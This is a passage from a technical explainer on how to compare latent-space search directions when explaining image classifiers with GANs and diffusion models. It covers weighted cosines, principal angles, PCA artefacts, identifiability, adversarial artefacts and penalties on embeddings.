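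Moving through the null space can still produce changes that people notice, though. In a test with 185 participants and four GANs, 48.5% reported seeing a change along the ten weakest eigenvectors, compared with 93.5% along the ten strongest, even though the steps along the strongest were 5 to 10 times shorter.

Adversarial examples show that a classifier may also respond to changes that people can hardly see. An H based on LPIPS would give such changes almost no weight. Wang and Ponce's method works with any differentiable measure of distance, so a researcher can instead compute H from the classifier's own hidden features. If the runs agree under one H but not the other, a faint change may be causing part of the effect.

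### A cosine weighted by image change

The matrix H leads to a cosine that counts each direction according to how much it changes the image:

cos_H(u, v) = uᵀHv / √(uᵀHu · vᵀHv)

Because H = JᵀJ, this is the ordinary cosine between Ju and Jv, the linear approximations of the changes that the displacements u and v make in the image features.

For example, two runs might produce the displacements u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3) in a two-dimensional space, where H is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.0001. The plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the runs seem to have gone in nearly opposite directions. For the weighted cosine, uᵀHv = 1 − 0.0009 = 0.9991, and uᵀHu and vᵀHv are both 1.0009, which gives 0.998. The runs made almost the same change to the image because they differ only in a dimension that hardly affects it. The reverse can also happen. If v is (−1, 3) instead, the plain cosine is 0.8 and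 the weighted cosine is −0.998.

The numerator and denominator of the formula must use the same H. *Extraction and integration of genetic networks from short-profile omic datasets* (2019) describes a hybrid measure for gene data that combines an ordinary dot product with weighted lengths, and notes that it can fall outside the range −1 to 1. In the example above, such a mixture would give about −8. For runs with different starting embeddings, the average H provides a common weighting.

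The weighted cosine also needs its own baseline. Ten directions account for 99% of the eigenvalue total in BigGAN, so the weighted cosine effectively compares two random displacements in ten dimensions or fewer. Smith and colleagues' formula then gives a standard deviation of at least about 0.3, compared with 0.06 for the plain cosine in 256 dimensions, so a weighted cosine of 0.4 would mean little. The researcher can get the right baseline by applying the same H to the control runs.

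Whitening also corrects for uneven dimensions, by rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes it for word embeddings, where directions with a large variance can otherwise dominate the cosine similarity. Whitening latent displacements could make comparisons worse, because it would magnify directions in which they vary little, including those that barely affect the image.

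### Abrupt changes in diffusion models

The weighted cosine assumes that H changes little over the length of a displacement. Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, found places in a diffusion model where this fails. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a deterministic sampler, and chose three starting noises z₀, z₁ and z₂. These define a flat slice of the latent space:

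z = z₀ + α(z₁ − z₀) + β(z₂ − z₀)

They generated 60,000 images for each of three such slices, with α and β between 0 and 1, and rescaled each z to a length typical of noise. They then estimated a metric closely related to H from the distances between the images' CLIP features.

The slices divided into regions, which the researchers call phases. Within a phase, the metric changed gradually and the shortest path between two images was almost a straight line. At the boundaries, the metric changed abruptly. In one place, the image switched between a mountain and a lion when α and β changed by about 0.00001. Magnifying the boundary revealed similar patterns at smaller and smaller scales, down to the limit of numerical precision. The boundaries stayed in place when the researchers used other feature extractors.

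A simple case shows how such jumps can arise. Suppose the training data are numbers very close to −1 or 1, and the model generates them from a standard normal latent. The model must map latents below 0 to values near −1 and those above 0 to values near 1, so a tiny step across 0 changes the output by almost 2. Lobashev and colleagues proved that this sensitivity grows without limit as the two clusters become narrower.

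If a displacement crosses such a boundary, the H at its start can't predict the change in the image. Two runs could have a weighted cosine near 1 and still end with different subjects. Generating a series of images along each displacement will often show a jump, and the researcher can then compare the parts before and after the jump separately.

The prompt in these experiments was "High quality picture, 4k, detailed", which leaves the subject open. A prompt such as "a photograph of an old man" would probably allow fewer jumps between subjects, but the study doesn't test this. H is also harder to estimate for a diffusion model than for a GAN. When Lobashev and colleagues approximated a metric like Wang and Ponce's by taking small steps and measuring the change, the resulting shortest paths turned frequently, which they attribute to noise in the estimate.

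### Comparing subspaces

Runs may use the same few directions but mix them differently. Suppose one pair of runs produces the displacements (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another pair produces (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Both pairs span the same plane, so any displacement you can make by combining one pair can also be made by combining the other. Yet every cosine between the pairs is 0.71 or −0.71, which looks like only partial agreement.

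Principal angles detect this. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to the ones already used, and so on. If the columns of matrices A and B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles. For the two pairs above, both angles are 0°. If the second pair were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the angles would be 0° and 90°, because the planes share only one direction.

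The same problem affects the eigenvectors of H. When two eigenvalues are close, a small change in H can rotate their eigenvectors into each other, so Wang and Ponce avoid comparing eigenvectors one by one. In their BigGAN example, an interpretable direction from an earlier method had only 50% of its squared length along its best-matching eigenvector, but 96% within the space spanned by the top ten.

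To compare groups of real runs, the researcher keeps the few directions that account for most of each group's displacements. Keeping too many guarantees overlap, since two 300-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space must share at least 88 dimensions. Even two random ten-dimensional subspaces typically have a largest cosine of about 0.25, because that cosine comes from the best-matching pair of directions. Groups of control runs give a fairer baseline here too. Multiplying all displacements by the square root of H beforehand makes the angles reflect changes in the image.

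### Comparing by effect

Geometry alone can't establish that two displacements do the same thing to the classifier. A more direct test is to add one run's displacement to another run's starting embedding, generate the image and score it. With 20 runs, there are 380 such transfers, and each needs only one new image and no further search. A made-up example with two runs, A and B:

| Displacement added | Gain in logit from start A | Gain in logit from start B |
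|---|---|---|
| A's | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| B's | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Control run's, same length | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Image A's displacement works almost as well on B's face as on A's, but image B's displacement has no effect on A's. Perhaps B's displacement adds glasses, and the person in image A already wears them. Averaging the two transfer results would hide this difference, so it is better to report both.

Two displacements can also transfer successfully while adding different features. For example, one might add grey hair and the other glasses, with each raising the logit by 2 on both faces. Looking at the images may show whether the features differ, and adding both displacements at once gives further evidence. If both add glasses, the second should raise the logit little after the first, whereas displacements that add different features can each raise it.

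The length of the starting embedding can affect how much a step changes the image. In the GAN used for the neuron experiments, Wang and Ponce found that lengthening an embedding mainly raised the image's contrast, while its direction determined the pattern. A step of 5 at right angles to an embedding of length 20 turns it by 14°, but at length 40 the same step turns it by only 7°, so the image changes less. A long straight step can also distort the image by carrying the embedding away from the sphere where ordinary embeddings lie, as *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) shows for zooming in on an object. Where this is a risk, the researcher can rescale the result to the usual length, as DOODL does with its noise, but must then also rescale the results of the control displacements.

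### Why plots of search paths mislead

Researchers often plot the path of a search using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the saved embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. A plot of the first two components may show a smooth curve from the start of the search to the end, but the curve alone doesn't show that the search followed a few meaningful directions.

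Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a walk without any goal produces the same picture. In a random walk, each step adds a new random vector to the current position. When the walk is long and the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the k-th component accounts for a share

6/(π²k²)

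of the variance. The shares are:

| Components | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| first | 61% |
| first two | 76% |
| first five | 89% |
| first 12 | 95% |
| first 66 | 99% |

The paths are also smooth. After t of n steps, the position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The position along the first component therefore moves steadily from one extreme to the other, as it would if the walk were heading towards a target. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1. The researchers confirmed these shapes in a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The result also holds if the steps have momentum, as in many optimisers, or are larger in some directions than others, provided they still spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

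The pattern arises because each position on a path is the sum of the steps before it. Positions close together in time share most of their steps, while the first and last positions share few. PCA therefore produces a direction that follows the positions' order in time.

The searches for neuron-activating images had the same form. The first component accounted for more than 60% of the variance and the first five for nearly 90%. The cosine waves also appeared in the runs driven by noise, so a dominant first component is evidence of a steady direction only if its share is clearly larger than in control runs. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found such an excess in PCA of an image classifier's weights during training, which suggests that training moved the weights in a consistent direction over long periods.

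PCA on one displacement per run avoids the problem, because independent runs have no order in time. For 50 unrelated displacements in 512 dimensions, each component would account for only about 1% to 3% of the variance. If the first component accounts for 30%, the runs have something in common, and the controls can show whether it comes from the classifier.

### Separately trained generators

Measures based on latent coordinates don't work across separately trained generators, even if both have 512 latent dimensions. The choice of axes can be arbitrary, so "older" might lie along the 7th axis in one model and along a mixture of 200 axes in the other. The cosine between the two directions would then be arbitrary too. These measures also don't work across different latent spaces of a single StyleGAN2 model.

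Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* that, under mild conditions, distances, angles and volumes can be determined even though the coordinates can't. These have to be measured through the outputs, as they are with H, and not in the raw coordinates. For example, rotating the latent space doesn't change the length of a path if that length is measured by how much the image changes.

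Directions have to be compared by their effects on images. Wang and Ponce moved along the strongest eigenvectors of several face GANs, including Progressive GAN and StyleGAN2, and found similar changes in head direction, apparent gender and age. To compare classifier searches in this way, a researcher can find embeddings for the same photographs in both generators, apply each generator's displacement, and measure the changes in the logit and in attributes such as hair colour. Differences in how well the generators reproduce the photographs will affect the comparison, so the researcher needs to score the unedited reconstructions first.

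## Why do separate runs find different directions?

Two searches for a higher "old" logit can end with displacements whose cosine is close to zero. There are several possible causes, and each leaves a different pattern across runs:

| Cause | Pattern across runs |
|---|---|
| Movement in the null space, which hardly changes the image | The plain cosine is low, but the cosine weighted by image change is high |
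| Several features that each raise the score | Runs fall into groups that make different edits, and each group's edit works on many images |
| Different starting images | Runs from the same image agree, but runs from different images don't |
| Local optima | Runs from almost the same starting point disagree, often with different final logits |
| A different penalty or step size | Runs agree when the settings match |

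Several causes can act at once. A researcher can separate them by running every combination of, for example, five starting images, four random seeds and two penalties, which takes 40 runs. Suppose the average weighted cosine is 0.9 between runs that differ only in seed, 0.8 between those that differ only in penalty, and 0.3 between those that differ only in starting image. The starting image is then the main cause. The seed has to change something in the search, such as the diffusion noise or a small random shift of the starting embedding, because otherwise every repeat gives the same result.

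### Different starting images

A direction found from one image can work on many others. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) used a diffusion autoencoder, whose encoder summarises each image as a vector, typically of 512 numbers. They made many small random changes to one image's vector, generated an image from each changed vector, and scored these images with the classifier. They then trained a small network to predict the score and the visible change from the vector. The network's gradient gave a direction that could flip the classifier's decisions across a whole dataset, although the step length had to be chosen separately for each image.

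Sobieski and Biecek also computed the directions along which the network's predictions curve most. These gave more varied explanations but worked on fewer images. Because the directions are at right angles to each other, Sobieski and Biecek expect them to change different attributes. But two directions at right angles can still make the same edit if they differ only in the null space.

### Local optima

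Suppose a classifier detects faces in profile, and one latent dimension z turns the head left or right. Let the logit be

s(z) = z² − z⁴/8

Suppose the logit, as a function of a latent coordinate z, has two peaks, at z = −2 and z = 2, both with a logit of 2. A gradient search from z = 0.1 climbs to 2, and one from z = −0.1 climbs to −2. Both searches succeed, but their displacements point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1 and an average of zero. If one peak were lower, a search that reached it would still stop there, because every small step away would lower the logit.

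The confidence of real classifiers also has many small local optima where a search can get stuck. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out that these occur even among realistic images, so using a generator doesn't remove them. Their method, SCE, avoids getting stuck by using a smoothed copy of the classifier, as *SCE-LITE-HQ* does. If runs disagree on the original classifier but agree on a smoothed copy, small local optima are a likely cause.

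With diffusion models, a tiny difference in the starting noise can also lead to a different kind of image. In *Early Semantic Commitment in Diffusion Sampling*, Reichherzer compared pairs of nearby noise seeds, some of which ended in the same kind of image and some in different kinds. The distance between the noisy states distinguished the two groups only once the image made up about 1% of the signal, but the model's estimates of the clean image already distinguished them at about 0.017%. Two searches can therefore be heading for different results while their noisy states are still as close as those of searches heading for the same result.

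### Penalties and step sizes

A penalty can turn a small difference between runs into a large one. Suppose two starting images have the gradients (2, 1.9) and (1.9, 2), and each search has to raise the logit by 2 with the smallest possible penalty:

| Penalty | Displacement from image A | Displacement from image B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | (0.53, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.53) | 0.999 |
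| Sum of absolute changes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The absolute penalty puts the whole change into whichever dimension is slightly more efficient. Bender and colleagues prefer such sparse edits because they are easier to understand. If a face is almost smiling, a clear change to the mouth explains more than a faint mixture of unrelated changes. But a sparse edit can leave out a feature that matters almost as much as the one it shows, so getting different sparse edits for two images doesn't mean that the classifier treats the images differently.

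Step sizes can have a similar effect. Augustin and colleagues used step sizes that let the search change the text embeddings far more than the noise. Reversing this imbalance could produce a different edit for the same classifier.

### Three directions for the same score

The remaining cause is that the scorer really does respond to several features. Kocasari, Bag and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties*, tested this by training several directions at once. They used BigGAN and the same kinds of scoring network as GANalyze, for memorability, emotional valence (how positive an image feels) and aesthetics. In place of GANalyze's single vector θ, they trained k small neural networks. Each takes an embedding z and returns a direction, so the direction can vary between images:

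F_i(z, α) = z + α·NN_i(z)

The loss combines GANalyze's squared loss for each direction with a penalty of 0.01 times the cosine similarity between each pair of edited embeddings. This penalty pushes the directions apart.

All three directions changed each score by similar amounts, but they changed the images differently. For memorability and valence, they gave the images different background colours and moved the subject to different positions. For aesthetics, they produced different object sizes, backgrounds and colour schemes. Combining any two directions also changed the score consistently.

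Kocasari and colleagues then increased the number of directions. They reported the results as cosine distances, which are converted to cosines here:

| Directions | Average rise in score | Average cosine | Lowest possible average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | −0.3 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.08 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.02 | −0.1 | −0.11 |

The last column is −1/(k − 1), the limit for k vectors. At that limit, vectors of equal length add up to zero, so their dot products with any gradient also add up to zero. If the score were linear, some of the directions would have to lower it. The smaller rise with ten directions may therefore come from the penalty rather than a shortage of features. The evidence for separate features is that three directions still raised the score equally well while making visibly different changes. The negative cosines aren't evidence of this, because the penalty pushes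 the cosines down.

### Why one direction would have misled

Kocasari and colleagues also compared their edits with GANalyze's on seven image properties. One was entropy, which measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the possible brightness levels. As the memorability or valence score rose, entropy fell with their method and rose with GANalyze.

The memorability network's score can rise whether entropy goes up or down. Entropy increases along GANalyze's direction and decreases in the other method's results. Someone who had seen only one of these results could have concluded that raising entropy, or lowering it, depending on which one they saw, generally raises the score. Entropy may have no effect of its own, its effect may be small enough for other changes to outweigh, or its effect may depend on the image.

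Goetschalckx and colleagues found evidence that entropy matters little to people. In their memory game, it was the only one of the seven properties without a significant relation to whether people recognised an image. They had used entropy to measure simplicity, because the more memorable images often looked less cluttered. But entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so a checkerboard has the same entropy as an image with one black half and one white half.

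For valence, the two methods also changed the main object in opposite ways. As the score rose, Kocasari and colleagues' edits made the object larger, squarer and more central, while GANalyze's made it smaller, less square and less central. Both methods increased redness, colourfulness and brightness for all three scores. These shared changes are better candidates for what raises the scores, but both methods use the same generator, which may tend to produce such changes together.

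Their method also followed the requested change in score more closely. The score rose by 0.90 per unit of α for memorability, 1.02 for valence and 0.62 for aesthetics, compared with 0.52, 0.28 and 0.27 for GANalyze in the same tests. A direction that adapts to each image can avoid the compromise of using a single vector for all images. The two methods therefore differ in flexibility as well as in the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which difference reversed the change in entropy.

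SCE, like *SCE-LITE-HQ*, blocks earlier edits to an image so that each new edit has to be different. Bender and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that changes its answer from "blond" to "not blond" if the hair gets darker or the person gains a beard. They usually asked for only one or two counterfactuals per image, because few distinct ones exist. Blocking earlier edits helps to reveal the alternatives, and repeating the search without blocking shows which alternative it tends to find.

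### Why the data do not fix the axes

Separately trained generators can disagree for another reason. Suppose z follows a standard normal distribution in n dimensions. Its density depends only on the length of z:

p(z) = (2π)^(−n/2) · e^(−|z|²/2)

A rotation R leaves lengths unchanged, so Rz has the same distribution as z. Now define a second generator that first undoes the rotation:

G′(z′) = G(R⁻¹z′)

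Then G′(Rz) = G(z), so both generators make the same images with the same probabilities. We can't tell from any amount of image data which set of axes is right.

For example, let z₁ control the smile and z₂ the hair colour in G. After a 45° rotation, changing z₁ alone by 1 moves both coordinates of G′ by 0.71. Each axis of G′ mixes smile and hair colour, although G′ generates the same images as G.

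The choice of latent axes can't explain why two runs on the same generator disagree, because both runs use the same axes. Rotating all the displacements together doesn't change the cosines between them. But rotation can change the result of a search that penalises the sum of absolute latent changes, because that penalty favours edits along single axes.

A disentangled representation keeps each underlying factor, such as smile or hair colour, in its own coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any latent distribution with a density and at least two independent coordinates, infinitely many transformations mix all the coordinates but leave the distribution unchanged. A representation that is disentangled for one version of the generator is therefore entangled for another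 that produces exactly the same data.

The result doesn't depend on the normal distribution's rotational symmetry. If the coordinates are uniform, one can convert each to a normal variable, rotate them and convert them back. The new coordinates are again independent and uniform, but each depends on all the old ones.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how disentangled the models were. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

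The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible dataset without further assumptions. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes, real data may have structure that leads some models to the right axes anyway. Several kinds of information can help to fix them:

- **Labels:** if some images have labels for smile and hair colour, training can assign each attribute to its own axis.
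- **Groups of images:** if two photographs are known to differ only in the smile, training can require that only one coordinate changes.
- **Time or interaction:** in a video, some factors change while others stay the same, and an agent that acts on its surroundings can see what each action changes.
- **Assumptions about the generator:** if independent factors combine linearly and aren't normally distributed, the data can determine the axes up to their order and scale. In general, this isn't true of nonlinear generators.

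A classifier provides some of this information, but only about its own score. If its logit is 2·smile + hair, the gradient is (2, 1) in the original axes, which mixes the two attributes. The search finds the direction that raises the score fastest, which may not match an attribute people have a name for.

After training, some of a generator's latent directions change the image far more than others, so they are no longer interchangeable. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Determinism of Randomness* about diffusion models, whose starting noise has no preferred direction. A direction can therefore be a real property of one generator even though the coordinates used to describe it are arbitrary.

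### Selecting seeds by confidence

Researchers sometimes look for agreement only among the most confident results. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, studied how this selection affects the structure found in diffusion noise. They generated 500,000 images for each of three datasets, including handwritten digits, with a deterministic sampler, so each noise seed always produced the same image. They labelled the images with a classifier and sorted them into ten groups by its confidence, measured as the gap between the two highest logits. They trained new networks to predict the label from the starting noise alone. For 170,000 faces, they used five groups and tested seven attributes, such as smiling.

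| Images | Most confident group | Least confident group | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 84.2% | 29.2% | 10% |
| Clothing | 81.4% | 43.6% | 10% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 47.0% | 18.1% | 10% |
| Faces, range over seven attributes | 74.3–89.2% | 48.9–52.2% | 50% |

In two-dimensional plots, the most confident digit seeds formed clear clusters only when the labels were used to choose directions that separate the digits. The least confident seeds were mostly mixed even then. The accuracies are better evidence, because they come from seeds that the networks hadn't seen in training. Accuracy was above chance even for the least confident group, so filtering didn't create the relation between seed and digit.

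Two controls support this. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the labels of the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on new seeds fell to 10.03%. When they generated digits with a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, accuracy stayed near 10% in every confidence group. The relation therefore depends on the fixed path from seed to image.

Filtering can still make a real but gradual relation look like separate clusters. Suppose a single latent number z follows a standard normal distribution, the label is "positive" when z is above 0, and confidence is the distance of z from 0. Keeping the most confident 10% leaves only values below −1.64 or above 1.64. A plot of these values would show two clusters with a wide gap, although the full distribution has one peak and no gap.

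Low accuracy in the least confident group can also come from unclear images. For CIFAR-10, even networks that saw the finished images matched the classifier's label only 41.4% of the time in that group, so poor predictions from the seed aren't surprising. The comparison is cleaner for the digits, where networks in the ninth of the ten groups matched 99.9% of the labels from the finished images but only 48.2% from the seeds. In the top group, they matched 84.2% from the seeds.

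Selecting runs by confidence can make searches seem to agree more than they do. If a researcher runs 100 searches and compares only the ten that reached the highest confidence, those ten may agree because one feature raises the logit further than the others. Their agreement is evidence about the most effective edit, but not about the other 90 runs. Applying the same filter to control runs and reporting results for every confidence group would show how much of the agreement comes from the selection.

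### What agreement between runs supports

If runs from many images and seeds agree more than control runs do, a new run with the same generator, classifier and search method would probably find a similar direction. The direction is therefore unlikely to result from chance in a single run, and is worth testing further.

Repeating a search doesn't remove a bias that all the runs share. Training GANalyze's memorability direction twenty times might well produce a rise in entropy every time, and the agreement would look convincing. Yet Kocasari and colleagues used a different search method and raised the same kind of score while entropy fell, a result that more repeats of GANalyze might have missed.

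Agreement between runs also doesn't show which part of a shared edit affects the classifier. In Chen and colleagues' generated faces, the labels for lipstick and heavy makeup agreed 93.7% of the time. Twenty runs could all find a direction that adds both, and a researcher might name it "lipstick" even if the classifier responds only to the eye makeup.

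## When does higher confidence come from an artefact?

Even when twenty runs of a search agree, they may all be raising the classifier's confidence through a pattern that people can't see. A generator can add faint textures as well as visible features such as lipstick, and the search keeps any change that raises the score. People who compare the images before and after will name the change they notice, which may account for little of the increase.

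Suppose one latent dimension lightens the hair and raises the "blond" logit by 1 per unit. Another 400 dimensions each make a barely visible change and raise the logit by 0.1 per unit. The gradient has length √(1² + 400 × 0.1²) = 2.24, so a step of one unit along it raises the logit by 2.24. The hair dimension moves by 0.45 and adds 0.45 to the logit. The other 400 move by only 0.045 each, but together they add 1.79, or 80% of the rise. An observer would see slightly lighter hair and might attribute the whole rise to it.

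Real generators can produce patterns that fool classifiers. *Latent Magic* (2023) searched the latent space of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder for changes that make classifiers fail. These changes fooled classifiers about as often as pixel changes did and were harder to see. They also carried over to other classifiers better than the two standard pixel attacks did.

Zaher and colleagues distinguish searches that leave the set of realistic images from searches that stay inside it and still find an adversarial example. A generator that makes only realistic images would prevent the first kind of artefact but not the second.

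### Faces that only the classifiers recognise

The clearest measurements come from privacy research. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face classifier searches a GAN's latent space for an image that the classifier assigns to a particular person, hoping to reconstruct that person's face. Researchers usually count the attack as successful if a second classifier, trained on the same photographs, also assigns the image to that person.

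Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, checked the results with Gemini 2.0, a model that takes images and text. They showed it each reconstruction beside four real photographs and asked whether the images were of the same person. On real photographs, Gemini accepted 93.8% of matching pairs and rejected 95.6% of non-matching pairs.

| Attack | Generator's training images | Second classifier names the target | Gemini sees the same person |
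|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | photographs of faces | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IFGMI | photographs of faces | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IFGMI | faces in works of art | 72.5% | 1.6% |

The last figure is below Gemini's rate of false matches, so the generator trained on art may never have produced the right face. The classifier still gave the intended name to almost three quarters of that generator's images.

In the first row, the second classifier accepted 94.6% of the reconstructions that Gemini accepted and 90.1% of those that Gemini rejected, so its acceptance is almost no evidence that the face is right. The "non-adversarial" rates for *SCE-LITE-HQ* also rely on a second classifier, so they may count some artefacts as real features.

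Ho and colleagues attribute the errors to adversarial patterns that transfer between classifiers. As a control, they labelled random photographs of other people with random names from the dataset. The second classifier agreed with only 0.94% of these labels, compared with 89% for the failed reconstructions. But a failed reconstruction may share the target's hair colour, age or face shape, which a random photograph usually won't, and this likeness could explain part of the difference. Photographs of people who resemble the target would be a better control.

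### How far can an embedding move?

A long search can also carry the embedding to places where the generator had little or no training. The length of an embedding z of 512 standard normal numbers is usually close to √512, or 22.6, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. An unrelated direction is almost at right angles to z, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the length after a step:

| Step at right angles to z | New length | Standard deviations above average |
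|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 24.7 | 3 |
| 15 | 27.1 | 6 |
| 20 | 30.2 | 11 |

A step of 10 directly away from the origin gives the embedding a length of 32.6, about 14 standard deviations above average. The generator is then extrapolating. If the image it produces is distorted, the classifier's score is unreliable too, because the classifier was trained on ordinary photographs.

An embedding can also be too short. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) points out that random draws almost never land near the all-zero embedding. The normal density, which is proportional to e^(−|z|²/2), is highest there, about e^256 times as high as at a typical embedding, but there is very little space near zero. The volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r^511, and multiplying this by the density gives a peak at r = √511,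 or about 22.6.

A normal length doesn't guarantee a typical embedding either. If all 512 numbers are 1, the length is √512, as usual, but the average is 1, whereas the average of 512 random draws is usually within 0.1 of zero. DOODL's rescaling would leave this embedding unchanged. It would also leave most of a long step in place. After a step of 10 along a direction fixed in advance, the rescaled embedding still has a component of about 9 along that direction, compared with about 1 for ordinary embeddings.

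### The "faciest" image

An online debate about *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) was about the difference between a likely image and a high-scoring one. Grace had used faces as an analogy for human values. A face without a nose looks wrong, yet machine learning systems learn to make faces without such omissions. A critic replied that the "faciest" possible image wouldn't look human. Another participant objected that "faciest" should mean the most likely face, and showed that a StyleGAN2 model makes an ordinary face when all its latent values are zero. Defenders of the criticism answered that for a system that optimises a score, the relevant image is the highest-scoring one, which exploits errors in the score.

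Sampling from a generator gives mostly normal images, but maximising a learned score often doesn't. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) made fooling images that, for almost every targeted class, CLIP scored as a better match for the class name than any real image of the class. Maximising likelihood doesn't keep images normal either. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg steered diffusion models towards their most probable images and got cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. For a face model, the likelihood estimates had a strong negative correlation with the amount of information in an image. A search for a classifier explanation combines a generator with a score to maximise, and the further the search goes, the more its result depends on the score's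 errors.

### Keeping the search close to home

One remedy is to penalise untypical embeddings. *CARINOX* (2025) penalises noise whose length would be improbable in a random draw. Tang and colleagues use a stricter penalty, for which they divide the noise into pairs of numbers, check whether the pairs have the average and covariance expected of random draws, and repeat this for random reorderings of the noise. The all-ones vector would fail this check even without reordering.

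Experiments tested the penalty on scores that conflict with the text prompt. When a search maximised brightness for the prompt "black duck", the duck turned white within 50 steps. Across 1,000 random seeds for each of two scores, brightness and darkness, the penalty kept the images closer to their prompts and slowed the search only slightly. With scores trained on human preferences, the images strayed less even without the penalty, so it made less difference. But when the search maximised an aesthetic score, the penalty stopped two other preference scores from falling.

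A white duck is a mistake if someone asked for a black one, but it correctly explains the brightness score, because white ducks are brighter. A penalty that keeps the duck black would hide this explanation.

Staying close in latent space also doesn't guarantee a similar image, as the jump from a mountain to a lion showed. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalises an estimate of how far the distribution of images has moved. Given the prompt "generate an image of a fly", Tang and colleagues' method produced an image with a high aesthetic score but no fly. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images in 80.3% of comparisons, although those images had lower aesthetic scores on average. With a larger image model, different prompts and a different score, the figure was only 55.8%. The artefacts returned when the penalty was too weak, and the score stayed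 low when it was too strong.

Penalising the distance between images has a similar drawback. Bender and colleagues describe ACE, which filters the classifier's gradient through a diffusion model and penalises the difference from the original photograph. In a later comparison, the version that penalises absolute changes switched the classifier's label from zebra to sorrel horse in only 47% of cases. Its images often changed so little that it was hard to tell which features mattered.

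*FuseDream* (2021) doesn't constrain the embedding. It makes CLIP's score harder to raise with artefacts by averaging it over many randomly recoloured, shifted, resized and partly covered copies of the image. A faint pattern then has to raise the score in most of the copies to have much effect, and the resulting images matched their text better. The same averaging could hide a real weakness, such as a classifier's dependence on one exact shade of a colour.

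### Training the classifier in latent space

*Clarity* changes the classifier. Its experiments start with an ordinary digit classifier and try to turn a 5 into a 1. A pixel search produced noise that didn't look like any digit, even though the classifier had been trained to resist adversarial examples. REVISE produced an arbitrary symbol to which the classifier assigned a probability of at least 0.99 of being a "1". Averaging the loss over 50 separately trained classifiers hardly helped.

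The researchers attribute this to the gaps between classes. Almost no training images lie between the fives and the ones, so a classifier trained on images can put its boundary anywhere in the gap, and its probability jumps there. The autoencoder squeezes the gap into a thin layer of latent space, close to the realistic digits. A search that enters this layer soon reaches a probability near 1 and stops, whether or not the image looks like a one. Averaging many classifiers smooths the jump, but only within the thin layer.

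A classifier trained on the 16 latent numbers changes its answer more gradually. A single one turned a 6 into a convincing 3, but its 1 still had artefacts. Averaging many such classifiers gave a clear 1. The evidence is mainly example images. The results on faces, which the researchers call preliminary, were broadly similar to those of REVISE, though REVISE sometimes also changed the person's gender or added makeup.

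The latent classifiers were about 96% accurate, compared with 99% for the ordinary ones, so they made about four times as many errors. They also can't respond to anything the encoder discards. If the ordinary classifier relies on a faint pattern that is lost in encoding, *Clarity*'s explanations won't show it, because they describe the latent classifier, which can't use that pattern.

### Consensus filtering

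Schrodi, Farid and colleagues, in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, keep the original classifier and discard parts of its gradient. They use the fact that a diffusion model contains a classifier of its own. By the formula behind classifier guidance, the difference between the model's noise predictions with and without a class label c, ε(c) − ε(∅), indicates how to make the image more typical of the class. At each denoising step, the method:

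1. computes the push that the classifier's gradient would give the latent;
2. computes ε(c) − ε(∅);
3. measures the angle between the two at each position in the latent grid;
4. sets the classifier's push to zero wherever the angle exceeds a threshold;
5. adds what remains to the noise prediction made without the class.

Suppose the threshold is 60° and the classifier's push at one position is (1, 0). If the diffusion model's difference there is (1, 1), the angle between them is 45° and the push stays unchanged. If the difference is (−1, 1), the angle is 135° and the push disappears. The method uses the diffusion model's class knowledge only to choose what to remove, so that knowledge adds no features.

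Schrodi and colleagues tested the filter on a ResNet-50 classifier with two diffusion models, one that takes class labels and one that takes text:

| Diffusion model | FID without filter | FID with filter | Answers flipped without filter | Answers flipped with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 21.7 | 14.0 | 98.4% | 83.1% |
| Text | 38.0 | 21.0 | 98.5% | 84.4% |

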